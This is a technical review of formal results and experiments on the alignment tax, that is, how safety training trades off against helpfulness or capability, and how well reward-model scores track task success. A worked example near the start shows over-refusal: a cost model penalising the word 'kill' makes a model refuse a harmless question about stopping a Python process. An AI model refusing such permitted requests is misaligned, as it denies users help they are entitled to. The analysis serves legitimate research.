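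Work on reducing such losses tends to look for the cause in the training process. *SAVeR²* (2026) removes the part of each safety update that would, to a first approximation, harm reasoning, and bounds the remaining harm by the sizes of the training steps and gradients. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) tries to confine safety training to the attention heads (small components of the network) where it interferes least with accuracy. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes safety alignment as a localised correction to what the model itself writes, and argues that imitating whole safe answers is poorly suited to making that correction.

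A faulty cost model can also produce a tax on harmless prompts, even if behaviour on each prompt is completely free. Suppose a user asks how to kill a Python process (a running program). An answer has h = 2, a refusal has h = 0, and both are harmless. If the cost model penalises the word "kill" and gives the answer a cost of 0.5, then with β = 1 and an even start, raising λ from 0 to 2 increases refusals from 12% to 27%. Average helpfulness falls from 1.76 to 1.46 with no gain in safety. This over-refusal happens only when the cost model's errors differ between responses to the same prompt, since an error shared by all of them would cancel. A cost model that favours refusals regardless of the request makes this kind of error, and the reward models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained on harmlessness data alone favoured refusals in this way.

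### What the rewards in published theorems were trained on

The best-known family of results on the constrained problem mostly uses rewards meant to measure helpfulness alone, so it mostly avoids the doubt that the threshold for γ would cast on many of the conclusions drawn from mixed scores. Huang and colleagues use the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues trained on separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness. Du and colleagues define their reward as a response's helpfulness, assume a separate cost, and run experiments on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has separate labels. Nguyen and colleagues state that their preference labels reflect helpfulness rather than safety, and use the same dataset. All three papers therefore depend on one labelling protocol, and they share the doubt about whether its annotators left safety out of the helpfulness ranking.

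The labels can still become mixed later. Nguyen and colleagues' theory calls for a very large safety penalty, but a large penalty makes training unstable, so they edit the data instead. They swap the preference when annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, and they drop the pair when both responses are unsafe. This is a sensible way to train a safe model, but the edited labels are no longer helpfulness labels. A reward model fitted to them would give safety enough weight to override any difference in helpfulness, so anyone who reused the dataset to measure helpfulness would get a heavily mixed score.

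None of these results gives the size of the alignment tax, because their benchmark is the best model that satisfies the safety requirement. Huang and colleagues prove that small errors in the reward and cost models lead to correspondingly small losses in the objective and breaches of the safety targets. Du and colleagues also bound the shortfall and the breach of the limit. Nguyen and colleagues prove that minimizing their training loss produces the best safe model if the model being trained is flexible enough. But the best safe model already lacks whatever helpfulness the requirement takes away, so a developer could match it perfectly and still have lost a great deal of helpfulness.

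They also do not prove that optimising whole responses for safety must reduce usefulness. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), another formal treatment, treats the conflict between helpfulness and safety as an empirical observation and keeps the two as separate criteria. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) claims that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance", but it includes this in its definition of the safety tax and supports it with experiments rather than a proof. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, recommends measuring safety, preference fit and task utility together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

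The covariance formula shows that a theorem of unavoidable loss can't hold for every measure of usefulness, since a measure that simply counts harm as a negative will always improve. Proving that this kind of training reduces harm-blind helpfulness requires assuming that harmful responses are more helpful, on average, than harmless responses to the same prompts. That assumption is plausible for red-team prompts but much less so for ordinary conversation.

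Researchers can also select data in which helpfulness and safety conflict. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025), which proposes dividing work between a helpful model and a cautious one, keeps only the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF where the responses differ in severity and the more helpful one is not the safer one. That leaves 3,552 examples. The paper states that it chose the hardest cases, and its helpfulness scorer is instructed to ignore policy concerns, so the measure is close to harm-blind. But because choosing the safer response in every remaining pair means giving up the more helpful one, the size of the trade-off on this data doesn't show how common the conflict is among the requests people actually make.

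### A reward that can never show a tax

*STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) presents a theorem about how to combine helpfulness and safety scores. The method trains a model to reason about the risks of a request before answering. It searches through possible lines of reasoning and needs a single score for each final answer. The model itself rates the answer's helpfulness, H, and safety, S, from −1 to 1. S is positive for safe answers and negative for unsafe ones.

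Zhang and colleagues want the combined reward R to have three properties:

- Every safe answer scores higher than every unsafe one.
- More helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers the reward of an unsafe one.
- There is some fixed level of safety at which differences in R equal differences in H, and some fixed level of helpfulness at which differences in R equal differences in S.

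They assume that the effect of a little more helpfulness on R depends only on S, through a continuous function F(S). Under that assumption, they prove that the last two properties hold if and only if

R = F(S) · H + S − k · F(S) + a constant,

where k is the fixed level of helpfulness in the third property, and F is positive for safe answers, negative for unsafe ones, zero at S = 0, and one at the fixed level of safety. The simplest choice that also satisfies the first property is F(S) = S with k = −1, which gives

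R = S · H + 2S = S · (H + 2).

H + 2 is always at least 1, so R has the same sign as S, and any safe answer scores higher than any unsafe one. In an example with invented ratings, a full answer to the cleaning-products question with H = 0.9 and S = −0.6 gets −1.74. A vaguer but equally unsafe answer with H = 0.1 gets −1.26. The safe partial answer, with H = 0.4 and S = 0.8, gets 1.92, and a refusal with H = −0.8 and S = 1 gets 1.2.

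A score of the form h − γc includes a penalty for harm, but a dangerous answer still scores higher for being useful. R lowers the score for that usefulness, which is reasonable because clear instructions for making poison gas are worse than confused ones. Developers choosing training data have good reason to prefer a score like R.

However, R cannot serve as a measure of usefulness in a trade-off theorem. Let c be 1 for unsafe answers and 0 for safe ones. By the first property, every safe answer to a prompt has a higher R than every unsafe one, so the covariance of R and c is negative whenever the model gives answers of both kinds. The average of R must then rise with λ, whatever the model, prompts or helpfulness ratings. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem because they use R to select reasoning steps for training but evaluate the finished models on separate benchmarks.

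### The safety-helpfulness ceiling

Experiments with several objectives often reach a point where more training on one makes another worse. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* that the prompts cause this. They say a plainly harmful request can hardly ever be answered both safely and helpfully, so sampling more answers to the same request can't produce better training data.

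The experiment used 16, 32 and 64 sampled responses to each prompt from a safety dataset and a helpfulness dataset. A language model graded helpfulness from 1 to 5, and LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, marked each response as safe or unsafe. On the safety prompts, more than 30% of responses got the lowest helpfulness grade, and taking more samples didn't raise the best grades. On the helpfulness prompts, the share of responses with a grade of 4 or 5 changed by less than two percentage points.

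They then trained models on preference pairs chosen from those samples, optimizing the objectives either one after the other or together. The table shows some of their results in percent. The helpful win rate is 50% for the starting model, and the last column is the unweighted average of the other two.

| Training | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7 | 50.0 | 48.4 |
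| Safety data only | 90.4 | 35.9 | 63.1 |
| Helpfulness data only | 30.0 | 68.3 | 49.2 |
| One after the other, 16 samples | 99.8 | 39.6 | 69.7 |
| One after the other, 64 samples | 97.5 | 46.4 | 72.0 |
| Both together, 16 samples | 99.5 | 54.4 | 77.0 |
| Both together, 64 samples | 99.4 | 54.3 | 76.9 |

The average column combines helpfulness and harmlessness, and it changes as the calculation predicts. Training on safety data alone lowered helpfulness by 14.1 points and raised harmlessness by 43.7 points. Any score that weights harmlessness more than about a third as heavily as helpfulness will therefore rise. The plain average weights them equally and rises by nearly 15 points.

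The calculated tax also depends on which model is used as the baseline. The models trained on both objectives together are more helpful than the starting model, so the tax is negative relative to that model, but it is about 14 points relative to the model trained on helpfulness alone.

To get past the ceiling, Huang, Lin and colleagues rewrite the prompts. Their method, MORA, finds prompts on which the model scores low for helpfulness and uses a language model to merge each one with a different kind of request. It keeps merged prompts that draw both acceptable and unacceptable responses from the model, picks the version with the widest reward gap between the two, and trains on the best acceptable response paired with the worst unacceptable one. They report gains of 5% to 12.4% on single objectives when training on them one after another, with harmlessness above 97%, and an average gain of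 4.6% when training on all of them together.

The covariance formula suggests why merging might help. If someone asks in one message how to make a toxic gas and how to ventilate a kitchen, a response can refuse the first request and answer the second very well. Some of the most helpful responses are then harmless, so helpfulness and cost are less strongly correlated. But the ceiling still applies when someone asks only about the gas. The 4.6% figure is weaker evidence than the gains on single objectives, because an average that includes harmlessness can rise without any gain in helpfulness.

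The explanation is only partly convincing, because some of the loss comes from training on the two objectives one after the other, regardless of what the prompts allow. Training on both together gave a helpful win rate almost 15 points higher with 16 samples per prompt, and 8 points higher with 64.

The sampling experiment also can't separate what a prompt permits from what one model tends to write. The cleaning-products question has a good partial answer, but a model that strongly tends to refuse might not produce it in 64 attempts. No value of λ would help much in that case, because the penalty only changes the probabilities of responses the starting model already gives. A better test would have people, or a different model, write safe answers to the same prompts and then grade those answers for helpfulness. If those answers also got the lowest grade, the prompts would be what limits the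 helpfulness of safe answers.

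## Theorems that define usefulness as correct answers or retained capability

The covariance formula predicts no alignment tax on a mathematics problem, because every answer to it is equally harmless. Wolf and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Young, however, derive formulas for how making a model safer affects its ability to solve such problems. They measure usefulness by the probability of a correct answer, the loss on capability data, or a first-order estimate of the change in a capability metric, rather than by a learned reward.

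### Steering and the probability of a correct answer

A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer produces a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. Steering means adding another vector to these while the model runs, with no further training. To find this vector, Wolf and colleagues take pairs of texts that show opposite behaviours, subtract one text's vectors from the other's, and extract the main direction in which the pairs differ. A coefficient r_e sets how much of the vector they add, and a negative value steers the model the opposite way.

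They measure alignment as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, which gives a score between −1 and 1. Their first theorem is a lower bound on that score:

alignment score ≥ tanh(m · r_e + arctanh(a₀))

Here a₀ is the score without steering, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The constant m reflects how cleanly the steering separates aligned from misaligned answers. In the middle of the curve, the bound rises almost linearly with r_e. The theorem assumes that steering favours every aligned answer over every misaligned one by at least a fixed margin, and a second version allows some exceptions.

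Helpfulness is the probability that the model gives the correct answer to a question. The second theorem is an upper bound on it. With the paper's constants gathered into two, A and K, it is

P(correct) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · A · (1 + K²r_e²/2)),

where P₀ is the probability of a correct answer without steering.

This bound depends on an assumption about random projections. Wolf and colleagues assume that when a question is unrelated to the steered behaviour, steering adds random noise to the logits of the likely answers, without favouring right answers over wrong ones. A logit is the score a model gives a candidate for its next word before picking one, and a one-point rise multiplies that word's relative probability by about 2.7. K measures how much noise each unit of steering adds to the logits.

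Noise of this kind lowers the correct answer's probability because, under the exponential function, raising a wrong answer's score adds more than an equal decrease removes. Suppose two wrong answers start out equally likely, and steering raises one's score by a point relative to the correct answer and lowers the other's by a point. The first becomes 2.72 times as likely relative to the correct answer, and the second 0.37 times. Together they are now 1.54 times as likely relative to the correct answer as before, which leaves less probability for the correct answer.

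The table gives both bounds for a model that starts with an alignment score of −0.5 and answers correctly 80% of the time, with m = 1 and K = 1.

| r_e | Alignment score, at least | P(correct), at most, if A = 1 | P(correct), at most, if A = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.800 | 0.889 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.780 | 0.877 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.727 | 0.842 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.571 | 0.727 |

When A = 1, the first half-unit of steering improves alignment a great deal, and the bound limits the loss of helpfulness to two points. Wolf and colleagues conclude that mild steering is efficient, since alignment improves linearly while helpfulness falls only quadratically.

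The theorem doesn't quite support that lesson. True helpfulness can be far below an upper bound, so a slowly falling bound doesn't guarantee that the loss is small. It also doesn't guarantee that there is a loss. Steering raises some wrong answers relative to the correct one and lowers others, and A is the smaller group's share of the wrong answers' total probability. A can't exceed one half, so the A = 1 column is an idealisation. With A = 1/2, the bound starts above the true value of 0.8 and drops below it only when K · r_e exceeds about 1.4.

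The bound can also fail if steering moves the correct answer above or below all the likely wrong ones. With T likely answers, the bound holds with probability 1 − 2/T, which is 80% for ten answers and 50% for a question with four options.

A direct calculation of the average over many questions tells us more about weak steering. If the noise on each answer's logit is independent and has standard deviation s per unit of r_e, the average probability of a correct answer changes by about

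−P₀ · s²r_e² · [P₀(1 − P₀) − Σq²],

where the sum runs over the starting probabilities q of the wrong answers. The change is quadratic, as Wolf and colleagues claim, but its sign depends on the question. If the model gives the correct answer 80% of the time and splits the rest evenly among three wrong ones, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 costs about three points. If the model gives the correct answer 10% of the time and one wrong answer 90%, the same noise adds about two points. Steering moves a confident model towards guessing, which is bad on questions that it usually gets right and good on those that it usually gets wrong. The paper contains a matching result for very strong steering, under which average accuracy on questions with N options can't end up above 1/N.

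### What the steering experiments add

The experiments support mild steering better than the theorem does. Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B, a model without safety training, towards refusing harmful instructions and disagreeing with racist statements. They also steered the safety-trained chat version the opposite way. A coefficient of 2.5 was enough to change the sign of the alignment score in every case.

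They then put the same vectors into the models and asked multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school and professional knowledge, on subjects such as international law and medical genetics. The probability of the correct letter was highest near zero steering and fell on both sides in roughly the predicted shape, towards 25% for strong steering. The chat version also did best near zero on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. This is a useful check because programs contain many tokens (words or parts of words), while the basic theorem covers only single-token answers.

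The fitted values of K lie between 0.33 and 0.66, and direct measurements of the noise give 0.1 to 0.4. At a coefficient of 2.5, with P₀ = 0.8 and A = 1/2, the fitted values put the upper bound between 0.86 and 0.77. The largest loss the theorem guarantees is therefore three points, and for much of that range it does not guarantee any loss.

The upper bound depends on r_e squared, so it is the same whether a developer steers a model towards safety or away from it. The chat model's scores also fell when the researchers made it more racist. Steering in either direction reduces helpfulness because it disturbs how the model handles unrelated questions. This is a drawback of using steering for safety, but it is not evidence that safety and correctness conflict.

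The random-projection assumption also excludes requests related to the behaviour being steered. The question about poisonous cleaning products is related to harmful behaviour, so there is no reason to expect steering against that behaviour to affect right and wrong answers alike. Wolf and colleagues suggest that their bound is still meaningful where no answer is strictly correct, because it measures how far steering has moved the model from its original behaviour, but that movement is a loss only if the original behaviour was good. They are more cautious about ordinary safety training, which makes many small changes to the model and may not necessarily add random noise to everything else, and they leave that case for later work.

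### Fine-tuning and the loss on capability data

Chen and colleagues study the reverse case, in which a developer fine-tunes a safety-trained model on a task such as coding while trying to keep it safe. The tax here is the part of the task that the model fails to learn because of the effort to preserve safety.

They measure safety and capability as gaps in log-likelihood, using safety data for the first and task data for the second. For a dataset of prompts with target outputs, the gap is the model's average value of −log P(target output), minus the lowest average that any model could reach. A gap of zero means that the model gives each answer to a prompt exactly as often as the dataset does.

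In their first strategy, the developer minimises the loss on the task data plus w times the loss on some safety examples. Companies don't always release their safety data, so these examples may be a substitute for the originals. The safety gap then has an upper bound with one part that shrinks in proportion to 1/w and others that grow with the differences between the substitute data and the original. For capability, the bound is

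capability gap ≤ w · Σ D(x) · KL(safety answers to x ‖ task answers to x).

The sum covers only prompts x that occur in both datasets, and D(x) is how often x occurs in the safety examples.

To prove this, Chen and colleagues imagine a model that gives the task data's answers to every prompt in the task data and the safety data's answers to all other prompts. Its capability gap is zero. Its safety loss exceeds the minimum only on the shared prompts, by exactly the KL divergences in the sum. The trained model minimises the combined loss, so its combined loss can't be higher than the imagined model's, and the bound follows.

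If the datasets have no prompts in common, the sum is empty and the capability gap is zero, however large w is. This agrees with the earlier result that there is no tax on harmless problems. Both results depend on the generous assumption that training on one prompt leaves behaviour on the others unchanged.

When the datasets do share a prompt but their answers differ, some loss is unavoidable because no model can match both. Suppose both datasets contain only the question about cleaning products. The task data give the full answer 90% of the time and a refusal 10% of the time, and the safety data have these figures reversed. With w = 1, the best compromise gives each response half the time. The capability gap is then 0.37, against an upper bound of 1.76. The bound is loose even in this simple case. The paper has no general lower bound, so its theorems limit how bad the trade-off can be without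 proving that one must exist, even though its title calls the trade-offs "fundamental".

In the second strategy, the developer uses no safety data and only limits how far the model's parameters can move from their starting values. If the limit is a distance ε, the safety gap can grow by at most ε times a constant for how steeply the safety loss changes nearby. For capability, the theorem gives

capability gap after ≤ capability gap before − G²/(2L),

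where G is the steepness of the task loss at the starting point and L limits how fast that steepness can change. The argument is that a single step downhill of length G/L would already lower the task loss by this much.

The printed theorem omits the condition that ε must be at least G/L, which is needed for the step to fit inside the limit. Setting ε to zero would leave the model unchanged, yet the formula would still give an improvement. When ε is smaller than G/L, the same proof guarantees an improvement of only εG − Lε²/2. This correction makes the trade-off easier to see, since a larger ε lets the model learn more of the task but weakens the safety guarantee.

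### Why log-likelihood is a different measure again

For a question whose only correct answer is a single token, log-likelihood is the logarithm of Wolf and colleagues' helpfulness, so the two measures contain the same information. With longer answers, they can be completely unrelated.

A target output might have 100 tokens, of which the first 99 are explanation and the last is the numerical result. One model gives each explanation token a probability of 0.9 and the correct result 0.1. Another gives each explanation token 0.8 and the correct result 0.9. The first model looks much more capable because its log-likelihood loss is 12.7 and the second's is 22.2. But given the explanation, the first gets the result right only 10% of the time, compared with 90% for the second. Log-likelihood measures how well a model predicts the wording of one particular text, and most of that text may have little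 to do with solving the problem.

It isn't a preference measure either, because no annotator compares two responses. Safety judgments can still enter through the target outputs. If the people or models that wrote them refused some requests or left out dangerous details, the evaluated model has to do the same to get a low loss, so the refusals count as capability.

In the paper's experiments, Chen and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B on Orca, a general collection of instructions with answers by GPT-4, and treated Orca as the safety data. Their safety gap therefore measures how well the model still imitates GPT-4's answers to requests for summaries and reasoning, rather than safety in the ordinary sense. When they varied w from 0.1 to 0.9, a smaller gap on this data came with a larger gap on the new task. This is good evidence that training a model on new data can compete with keeping what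 it learned from old data, but the experiments did not test whether refusing harmful requests competes with coding skill in the same way.

They also found the smallest capability gap on a dataset of code edits and a larger one on Alpaca, which like Orca contains general instructions. They attribute the difference to overlap, but here they use the word loosely to mean similar topics, whereas in the theorem it means identical prompts. Datasets on similar topics may share no prompts, in which case the theorem predicts no loss. Interference inside the network seems a more likely cause, and the theory leaves it out. The comparison is shaky in any case, because the gaps are averages over very different texts, code and prose.

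### Safety and capability as directions

Young's theory concerns interference inside the network. It starts from the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions in the space of their internal vectors. One direction represents safety, and each capability has its own direction, the one that raises a chosen metric fastest. Safety training shifts the vectors, and the KL penalty limits the length of that shift to a budget B. The safety gain ΔS is the distance moved along the safety direction, and the capability change ΔC is the distance along the capability direction.

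If the angle between the two directions is α, the greatest safety gain available for a given capability change is

ΔS = ΔC · cos α + sin α · √(B² − ΔC²).

The formula follows from trigonometry. Moving ΔC along the capability direction leaves √(B² − ΔC²) of the budget for movement at right angles to it. The safety direction has a component of cos α along the capability direction and a component of sin α at right angles to it. Adding the two movements' contributions to safety gives the formula, and some shift always attains this maximum.

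If capability must stay the same, ΔC is zero and the most safety available is B · sin α. Young defines the tax rate as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the capability direction, which is cos²α, so this maximum equals B · √(1 − tax rate). The table lists its values for a budget of 1.

| Angle α | Tax rate | Safety gain with capability fixed | Capability change at the greatest safety gain |
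|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87 | +0.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The signs in the last column matter more than the tax rate, which is the same at 0° and 180° because squaring the cosine removes its sign. According to the formula, an angle of zero is the best case, because ΔS equals ΔC and safety and capability rise together. The safety gain with capability fixed is zero there only because neither can rise without the other. Young describes an angle of zero as the worst case, in which every safety gain reduces capability by about as much, but the formula gives that one-for-one loss at 180°.

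The confusion may come from the definition of the safety direction, which Young says measures "safety-relevant content". If that means dangerous knowledge, making the model safer means moving against the direction, and an angle of zero is the bad case. But in the formula, movement along the direction is a gain. The paper's result on negative taxes, in which improving a capability also improves safety, fits the formula better than the description does.

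At angles between 0° and 90°, a milder trade-off remains. A developer who spends the whole budget on safety gets less capability than one who spends it all on capability, but either choice improves both the model's safety and its capability.

With several capabilities, the safety direction is projected onto the subspace they span, so adding a capability can raise the tax rate but never lower it. Suppose sixteen capabilities have directions at right angles, and each has a cosine of 0.2 with safety. Any one of them has a tax rate of 0.04, and keeping it fixed leaves 98% of the possible safety gain. Keeping all sixteen fixed has a joint tax rate of 0.64 and leaves 60%. The size of the tax therefore depends on how many capabilities a researcher decides to protect.

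Young expects part of the tax to shrink as models grow. Two unrelated directions in a space of d dimensions overlap slightly by chance, with an average squared cosine of 1/d, so a hundred unrelated capabilities would add about 0.024 to the tax rate in 4,096 dimensions and half as much in 8,192. Overlap that comes from the tasks themselves would remain. For instance, persuasive writing and manipulation both require a good model of what the reader believes. The prediction is testable, but it assumes that unrelated features are arranged at random, which may not be true in trained networks.

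Steering tests the limits of the theory. The random noise in Wolf and colleagues' theorem has no tendency to favour correct answers, so on average it corresponds to the 90° case, where Young's formula gives a tax of zero. Accuracy on MMLU still fell. This is consistent with the formula, which includes only effects proportional to the size of the shift, because the loss from noise grows with the square of that size and becomes noticeable when the shift is large.

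### Whether anyone has measured the capability subspace

A capability direction can be defined for any differentiable metric, such as the probability of a correct answer, the loss on capability data, or the average score from a reward model. Benchmark accuracy does not qualify directly, because a tiny change to the model usually leaves the number of correct answers the same.

A reward model's helpfulness score can include judgments of harm, and the tax rate may be the same whether or not it does. Suppose that the direction that raises harm-blind helpfulness fastest lies at 120° to the safety direction, so that the two conflict. If a mixed score, h − γc, replaces harm-blind helpfulness, with γ = 1 and equal sensitivity to both parts, the new capability direction is the sum of the two old directions and lies at 60° to the safety direction. Capability and safety can now improve together, but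 the tax rate is 0.25 in both cases.

Young reports no measurements, so the paper's subspace isn't based on benchmarks or preferences. Young notes that several earlier findings fit the theory, including methods that reduce the tax by confining safety updates to directions that capabilities don't use. The paper doesn't count these findings as evidence, since many other theories would fit them too.

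The training method of Sun and colleagues includes something close to the missing measurement. They take small datasets for abilities such as reasoning, coding and truthfulness, and compute the gradient of the loss on each with respect to the model's parameters. These gradients span what they call the general-capability subspace, which they recompute periodically because it shifts during training. They use losses because benchmark scores are often not differentiable or take too long to compute at every step. The subspace therefore reflects log-likelihood on reference answers and uses no preference labels. But it is a subspace of the parameters, and Young's theory concerns the vectors that the model computes from them, so its angles can't be put directly into the formula.

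Young also classifies helpfulness, like harmlessness, as a safety objective. A model that becomes less helpful as it becomes less harmful therefore incurs no alignment tax, because the loss comes from a conflict between two safety objectives. The paper argues that holding a capability fixed can ease such a conflict. Suppose the helpfulness and harmlessness directions have a cosine of −0.2, and reasoning has a cosine of 0.5 with helpfulness and −0.5 with harmlessness. If the developer holds reasoning fixed, the cosine between what remains of the two directions is 0.07, and the conflict is gone. The paper states this as a general rule for capabilities that overlap with the two objectives in opposite directions, but the rule has exceptions. If the three cosines are instead −0.5, 0.9 and −0.1, holding reasoning fixed changes the cosine between the two objectives from −0.5 to −0.95, which makes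 the conflict much worse.

### The utility measures compared

None of these three theories deals properly with dual-use requests such as the cleaning-products question. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) derives a trade-off for such requests that remains even when usefulness means task success, because legitimate and harmful users need the same answer and an attacker can imitate a legitimate request.

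The table sets these results beside the constrained training problem, in which usefulness is a learned reward.

| Result | Utility measure | Can safety judgments enter it? | Source of the trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained training with a learned reward | Average reward score | Yes, through the annotators' labels | More harmful responses to a prompt tend to score higher |
| Wolf and colleagues, steering | Probability of the correct answer | Only if the answer key reflects them | Steering adds noise to unrelated answers |
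| Chen and colleagues, penalty on safety loss | Log-likelihood gap on task data | Yes, through refusals or omissions in the target outputs | The two datasets answer the same prompt differently |
| Chen and colleagues, limit on parameter movement | Log-likelihood gap on task data | Yes, in the same way | The model can't move far enough to learn the task |
| Young, geometry of directions | First-order change in any differentiable capability metric | Yes, if the metric is a mixed preference score | Safety and capability directions conflict or compete for a limited budget |
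| *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* | Useful answers to dual-use requests | They needn't, since help to attackers counts separately | The same answer serves legitimate and harmful users |

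## Whether a reward-model score predicts task success

If reward scores rose and fell with task success, researchers could convert an alignment tax measured in reward into a number of failed tasks. Theorems about learned rewards and theorems about correct answers would then differ mainly in their units of utility.

A reward-model score can fail to predict task success for two reasons. First, annotators' safety judgments can build a penalty for harm into the score, which makes the measured tax smaller than the loss of harm-blind helpfulness. Second, the score can have a style bias, rewarding features unrelated to success, such as length. Style bias can distort the tax in either direction. Suppose a reward model adds half a point for every 100 words, and safety training replaces a 300-word answer with an equally correct 100-word one. The reward falls by a point, although task success is unchanged.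 If the training instead adds 200 words of warnings to the original answer, the reward rises by a point, and success is again unchanged.

Length is the best-known source of bias in reward scores. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, cite earlier work by Singhal and others that found a strong correlation between reward scores and text length. A subtler bias involves the base model, the existing language model from which developers usually build a reward model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had reward models score eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. The reward models tended to rank text from their own base model's family higher than other reward models did. A safety-trained model whose wording drifts away from that family's could therefore lose reward without getting worse at any task.

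### Evidence that scores track correctness

RewardBench 2 tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of the domains, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model passes if it gives the right one the highest score. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The researchers checked every mathematics item by hand and used small programs to check whether responses obeyed precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

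The model with the best overall result, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork, passed 98% of the items where the wrong responses were off-topic and 97% of the safety items. It passed 78% of the mathematics items and 66% of the items with precise instructions. Its scores clearly contain information about correctness, but it did worst on mathematics and precise instructions, the two domains where success is easiest to define.

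Safety makes up a sixth of the overall result, so the result isn't a pure test of task success. For example, when a user asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, the benchmark counts a refusal as the right response. A reward model can therefore improve its overall result by penalising harm.

The sixth domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether a reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right answers. This matters for measuring a tax, because if "red" scores two points more than "green", a model that switches from "red" to "green" loses two points of reward but is still correct.

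Malik and colleagues also used best-of-N sampling to test whether reward models can pick out successful responses. A language model wrote 16 responses to each problem from seven benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, coding, reasoning and factual knowledge, and each of 113 reward models chose the response it scored highest. The reward models' results on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with how well their chosen responses did on the seven benchmarks.

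This is good evidence, because the reward model always chooses between responses to the same prompt, where its scores are comparable. However, the researchers chose a fairly weak model to write the responses, because stronger models got so many of the problems right that the reward model's choice mattered much less.

### Why a correlation across reward models isn't enough

Malik and colleagues found an even higher correlation among 17 reward models they trained themselves. They tested these models on another benchmark, PPE, which has one set of human preferences from a public chat site and another set of correct and incorrect answers to problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The models' accuracy on the two sets had a correlation of about 0.93.

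Each data point in this correlation is a whole reward model. The correlation of 0.93 means that models which predict preferences well also tend to identify correct answers well, perhaps because they started from better language models or had cleaner training data. It doesn't establish that a response with a higher preference score is more likely to be correct. It also doesn't measure how well any model does either job, since it would still be 0.93 if every model's accuracy on the correctness set were 20 points lower.

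Much of the correlation also comes from three very poor models trained on deliberately reversed preference labels as a control. Without them, the correlation calculated from the published scores falls to about 0.63. One of the three matched human preferences 62.2% of the time, slightly more often than a normally trained model (61.8%). On the correctness set, the reversed-label model scored 54.5%, compared with 61.6% for the normally trained one.

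Testing whether a reward model's score rises with task success requires comparing the scores it gives to right and wrong responses to the same prompts.

### Wrong solutions that outscore the reference

In *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested several reward models because they needed one to help select training data. They had each reward model score a language model's solutions to the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, along with the reference solutions. They counted how often a wrong solution scored above the reference solution to the same problem.

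Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward had the fewest such cases, so it was chosen and checked on 4,919 harder problems. It scored a wrong solution above the reference in 136 cases, or 2.76%.

That figure overstates the reward model's reliability because the 4,919 cases include all the problems that the language model solved correctly, where there was no wrong solution to misjudge. The GSM8K results allow a fairer calculation. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows how often each reward model scored a solution by Llama-3.1-8B above the reference.

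| Reward model | Correct solutions above the reference | Wrong solutions above the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-70B-Reward | 63% | 20% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 33% | 20% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 97% | 67% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, v0.2 | 49% | 32% |

The chosen reward model therefore scored about one wrong solution in five above the reference. All four models scored correct solutions higher than wrong ones on average, but the size of the gap varied greatly. Nemotron and URM had the same error rate on wrong solutions, but only Nemotron scored most correct solutions above the reference.

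The first Skywork model seems to have a strong style bias. It scored nearly all correct solutions and two thirds of the wrong ones above the reference, probably because GSM8K's reference solutions are terse, while a chat model explains every step. The second version reduced the problem considerably.

Dokmeci and colleagues judged correctness by comparing each solution with the reference answer, not by its reward score. They then used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring correct solution and the highest-scoring wrong one for each training pair. Keeping these steps separate seems sensible.

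### Scoring a solution without the question

Some reward models learn from labels that mark solutions as correct or incorrect rather than from human preferences, which is a reason to expect their scores to measure success reliably. Xu and colleagues tested several of these models with altered inputs. They removed the question in one condition, cut off the second half of the solution in another, and paired the solution with a question from a different problem in a third.

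The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on four mathematics benchmarks when a reward model is used to pick the response it scores highest. The first results column is for a strong 7-billion-parameter solver with 16 responses per problem, and the second is for a weak 1-billion-parameter solver with eight. Each solver had a different reward model.

| What the reward model saw | Strong solver | Weak solver |
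|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and whole solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Whole solution, no question | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Question and first half of solution | 64.6 | 32.6 |
| Whole solution, wrong question | 65.4 | 24.0 |

The reward model lost surprisingly little of its benefit when it wasn't shown the question. With the weak solver, the improvement fell from 10.4 points to 7.4. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score solutions on coherence and completeness, not on whether they answer the question.

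The results support a weaker conclusion. A worked solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and goal, so a reader without the question could often reconstruct it and spot a mistake. The models also clearly used the question when they had one. When they were given the wrong question, the weak solver's results fell to about what they were without selection. Changing the numbers in a question affected the scores more than removing the question did, especially on GSM8K.

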